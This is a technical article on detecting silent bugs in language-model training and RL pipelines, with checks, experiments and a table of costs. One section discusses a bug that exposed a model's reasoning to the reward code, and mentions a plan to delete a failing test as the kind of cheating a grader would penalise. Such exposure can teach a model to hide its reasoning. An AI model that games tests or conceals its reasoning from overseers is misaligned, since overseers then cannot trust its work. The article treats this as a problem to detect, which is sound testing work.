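In one case, the code that loaded OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b swapped the rows and columns of 32 tables of weights. The tables were square, so their dimensions still looked right. Training started at a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48, but the loss then fell. The run passed because the whole-run check tested only whether training was stable. A coding agent noticed the mistake while reading the loading code, and the comparison of gradients confirmed it.

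Wen and colleagues had a narrower range of workable tolerances than TTrace's tests suggest. They measured how much gradients varied between identical runs and between levels of precision, and failed a group of gradients if its error was more than four times the larger of these. Steps without a known defect reached 3.44 times that level, while steps that failed because of a known defect started at 4.35. A limit of 3 would therefore have raised false alarms, and a limit of 5 would have missed at least one defect. Where a tolerance might be too loose, they also put a known fault into a copy of the data and trusted the check only if it detected the fault.

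### Rules learned from healthy runs

Some errors appear only at full scale or after many steps, when no reference run is available. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes TrainCheck, a tool that checks a run against rules learned from other programs. It records which functions healthy example programs call and how their weights change, proposes rules that fit these records, and works out when each rule applies. During a new run, it reports any rule the run breaks.

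The main example from Jiang and colleagues is BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion weights that a project led by Hugging Face trained in 2022 on 384 graphics processors. The processors divided most layers between them, but each kept a full copy of some small layers that was supposed to stay identical across processors. DeepSpeed limited the size of the gradients for these layers on only the first processor. The copies drifted apart as a result, but the loss looked normal. The developers noticed after 10 days while investigating something else, and took another 9 days to merge the copies and limit the damage. When Jiang and colleagues reproduced the error, it first took effect in the second training step, and TrainCheck reported it in the third.

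TrainCheck caught 18 of 20 reproduced real-world errors, each within one step of the faulty code taking effect. One of the two it missed made training stop early because of a wrong step count, which TrainCheck does not track. Detectors that monitored the loss, accuracy and size of the gradients together caught only two of the 20, both in runs where the model had stopped learning. TrainCheck also found six previously unknown errors.

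The team tested for false alarms on 63 programs without known bugs. The false-alarm rate was below 2% when TrainCheck had learned its rules from five or six programs, and below 5% when it had learned from two or three. But because the tool learns thousands of rules, even a low rate can produce many reports to read. In one investigation it reported 100 violations, of which 52 came from the error and 48 were irrelevant. The irrelevant ones were quick to dismiss, since many were about the program not using a function it had no reason to use.

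TrainCheck stores a short fingerprint of each array of weights instead of the values themselves. The fingerprints show whether two copies are equal, but not whether a gradient is 10% too large, so TrainCheck would probably miss the averaging error. It can also learn an error as a rule if all of its example programs contain it.

A monitor can instead learn to recognize typical failures. Zhang and colleagues put artificial faults into OpenRLHF runs and trained a monitor of this kind on signals such as the reward, the KL penalty and the length of answers. Its F1 score, which combines the share of faults caught with the share of alarms that were right, was 88% for obvious faults and 74% for subtle ones. These scores probably overstate how well it catches silent errors, because the team kept a faulty run only if its records showed the expected signs of the fault. Only 11 of the 779 runs were healthy,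 which is too few to measure false alarms well.

### One token with two probabilities

The program that generates answers in an RL library should give each token the same probability as the program that trains the model. In August 2025, Yao, Liu and colleagues compared the probabilities from vLLM, a common generator, with those from the trainer FSDP and found large differences. For some tokens, one program gave a probability of 1 and the other gave 0.

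They first suspected vLLM and changed it to report the probabilities it had really used and to calculate its last layer more precisely. According to their 2026 lecture, *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch In Modern RL Systems*, this helped but didn't close the gap. The two programs perform the same operations with different code, and the small differences grow from layer to layer. For an answer a with reward R(a), the training step should follow the average of

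R(a) ∇log π_train(a)

over answers drawn from π_train, the trainer's version of the model. The libraries calculated the same quantity but averaged it over answers from the generator's version.

A small example shows the effect. Suppose the model must choose between tokens A and B, which lead to equally good answers, each with an advantage of 1. The trainer gives each token a probability of 50%, but the generator chooses A 60% of the time. With respect to the log-odds of A, the gradient is 0.5 when the model writes A and −0.5 when it writes B. The average should be

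0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0

because neither token is better. The library gets

0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1

and makes A more likely for no reason. If both tokens had an advantage of −1, it would make A less likely. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, prove the general rule. At points where the answer is going well, the error pulls the trainer towards the generator's probabilities, and where it is going badly, the error pushes the trainer away from them.

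Measuring the damage from a mismatch requires a run without it. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) describes VeXact, a generator whose probabilities match the trainer's exactly. When a 30-billion-parameter model was trained using vLLM, its reward on test problems rose to 0.293, then fell to 0.067 after step 280. With VeXact, the reward reached 0.534. Only the generator differed, so this is strong evidence that the mismatch alone can ruin a run. In a GRPO experiment with a smaller model, the reward was already falling during the first 700 steps, but the usual estimates of drift stayed close to those of the healthy run.

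The most common remedy multiplies each token's term by π_train/π_gen, the trainer's probability divided by the generator's. In the example, A gets a weight of 0.5/0.6 and B a weight of 0.5/0.4, and the average gradient returns to zero. But if the generator writes a token it gave a probability of 0.1% and the trainer gives that token 10%, it gets a weight of 100. Yao and colleagues therefore cap the weight, which brings back part of the error but keeps a few tokens from dominating the update. verl, OpenRLHF and SkyRL soon added this correction.

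A better cap may depend on how confident the trainer is. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a disagreement of the same size, measured in log-odds, changes the ratio much more for an unlikely token than for a likely one. They use

weight = min( π_train/π_gen, 1 + λ(1 − π_train) )

where λ is a constant that the developer chooses. This cap is strict for tokens the trainer considers nearly certain and looser for the rest. It had the best average among the corrections they compared on three mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts. The mismatch is especially severe in such models because the two programs can choose different parts.

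Other developers try to remove the cause of the mismatch. *FP8-RL* (2026) summarises an argument that bfloat16 rounding is a root cause and that FP16, a format with more digits, reduces the gap. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) makes the results of vLLM and FSDP match to the last bit. Exact matching slows the programs, because they can no longer use the fastest order of calculation for each batch.

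By late 2026, no single correction worked for every cause. Li and colleagues trained a small model on arithmetic puzzles with two kinds of imperfect generator. One used low-precision numbers, and the other kept its original weights while the trainer updated its own, as happens for a time in systems that don't make the trainer wait. They tested capped weights and centering, which subtracts the average pull towards the generator. When the generator closely matched the trainer, the model solved 46.5% of the test puzzles.

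| Correction | Low-precision generator | Generator with old weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Capped weights | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |

Centering was enough for the low-precision generator, but with old weights it did worse than capped weights. No method in the table fully made up for old weights. These runs lasted only 40 steps and used 64 test puzzles, so small differences mean little.

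Not everyone needs a correction. Yao and colleagues found that when the mismatch was small, their correction did no harm but didn't always help, and that the mismatch may be negligible on simple tasks. Users can measure it first with a tool such as Swift, which has an option to record the mismatch without changing the training.

### Changing only the reasoning

Differential testing can also use one program and two inputs that should give the same result. Redwood Research suggests this test for the error at Anthropic that exposed a model's chain of thought to the reward code. The tester changes only the reasoning in randomly chosen episodes and scores both versions of each. If the reward code doesn't use the reasoning, the reward should stay the same.

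When the grader is a language model, it may score the same episode differently each time, so the tester also has to score unchanged episodes more than once. Suppose the score varies with a standard deviation of 1 point and a visible plan to cheat lowers it by 3. The difference between two single scores has a standard deviation of 1.4, so a drop of 3 could be chance. If the tester scores each version four times and compares the averages, the standard deviation of the difference falls to 0.7, and a drop of 3 is much less likely to be chance.

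Replacing one harmless paragraph of reasoning with another might not affect the reward even if the grader reads both. It would be better to insert something the grader should react to, such as a plan to delete a failing test. The comparison shows whether the reasoning influences the reward, but the reward code could receive the reasoning without using it. In a computer task where only success counts, the comparison could miss exposed reasoning that starts to affect the reward later, when someone changes the grader.

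Unlike an audit by a reader, this test can run automatically on thousands of episodes, so it is better suited to catching rare errors, such as the one that exposed 0.1% of episodes for Opus 4.8. Redwood proposes the test but reports no trial of it.

### Programs that fail together

If nobody trusts any existing version, a researcher can write a new one from the paper. How much that helps depends on whether the two versions contain different mistakes. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which programmers at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. They ran each version on a million test inputs. If two versions each independently fail on one input in 1,000, they should fail together on only one in a million. The versions were individually very reliable, but several of them failed on the same input much more often than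 they would have if their failures were independent. The programmers had made similar mistakes despite working separately, particularly on the harder parts of the problem.

Developers of training libraries discuss their work and copy formulas and code from each other, so different libraries can contain the same error. All five PPO implementations that Liu and colleagues examined divided by the length of the answer, so comparing any two of them would not have exposed the division. The wrong gradient for the KL penalty was in the GRPO paper's pseudocode. Someone who carefully reimplemented GRPO from the paper would have got the same gradient as TRL and taken the match as confirmation that it was correct.

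Even running the same operation on two kinds of hardware may not be much of an independent check. Wen and colleagues note that comparing CPU and GPU results missed 30 of the 31 silent bugs that an earlier tool, TransFuzz, had found. Presumably the CPU and GPU versions shared the faulty logic.

A more independent reference calculates the answer by a different method. For the KL penalty, a tester could use a toy model with a vocabulary of three tokens and calculate the penalty exactly by summing over all three. The tester could then change each weight slightly and measure how the penalty changes. The average gradient from the library should match these measurements. This test needs only the definition of the penalty from the GRPO paper, but the tester has to think of checking the gradient as well as the value.

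### The cheapest check for each error

Most of these checks are quick once somebody knows where to look, but finding the right settings in advance is harder. The DeepSpeed error occurred only with both CPU offloading and more than one micro-batch, so a tester who started with neither and changed one setting at a time would have missed it. Ten on/off settings have 1,024 combinations, which would take about 15 hours to test at TTrace's 54 seconds each. Testing the basic recipe, each change alone and every pair of changes would take 56 runs, or about 50 minutes, and would have triggered the DeepSpeed error if the basic recipe used ZeRO stage 2.

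In the table, "shown" means someone used the check, or a close variant, and it exposed the error. "Inferred" means the check should work, given how the error behaves, but no one has published a trial of it on the original faulty code. The 54 seconds and the 2% are measurements, and the other figures are rough estimates.

| Error | Cheapest check | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed reward at OpenAI | Read a few outputs during training | Minutes | Inferred, since the team looked only after the run |
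| Rounded token positions in Gemma | Compare intermediate values with Google's code | Hours | Shown |
| Averaging error | Process texts of different lengths as one batch and as several micro-batches | Minutes | Shown, using loss curves |
| Gradients lost in DeepSpeed | Compare one update with and without CPU offloading | Minutes | Inferred, though DeepSpeed now has a test for it |
| Wrong gradient for GRPO's KL penalty | Compare the average gradient with an exact one for a toy model | Hours | Inferred |
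| Whole-answer ratio in TRL's KL penalty | Read the code beside DeepSeek's formula | Hours | Shown |
| Division by answer length in PPO code | Read the code beside the PPO formula | Hours | Shown |
| Diverging copies of layers in BLOOM | Check that the copies stay equal | Typically under 2% of training time | Shown in a reproduction |
| Wrong token lookup in Megatron-LM | Compare one step with a single-processor run | 54 seconds | Shown in a reproduction |
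| Mismatch between generator and trainer | Calculate each token's probability in both programs | One extra pass over the answers | Shown |
| Reasoning exposed to Anthropic's reward code | Change only the reasoning and score the episode again | Hours to set up | Inferred |
| First reward missing from Gymnasium's log | Run episodes with a known length and return | Minutes | Shown |
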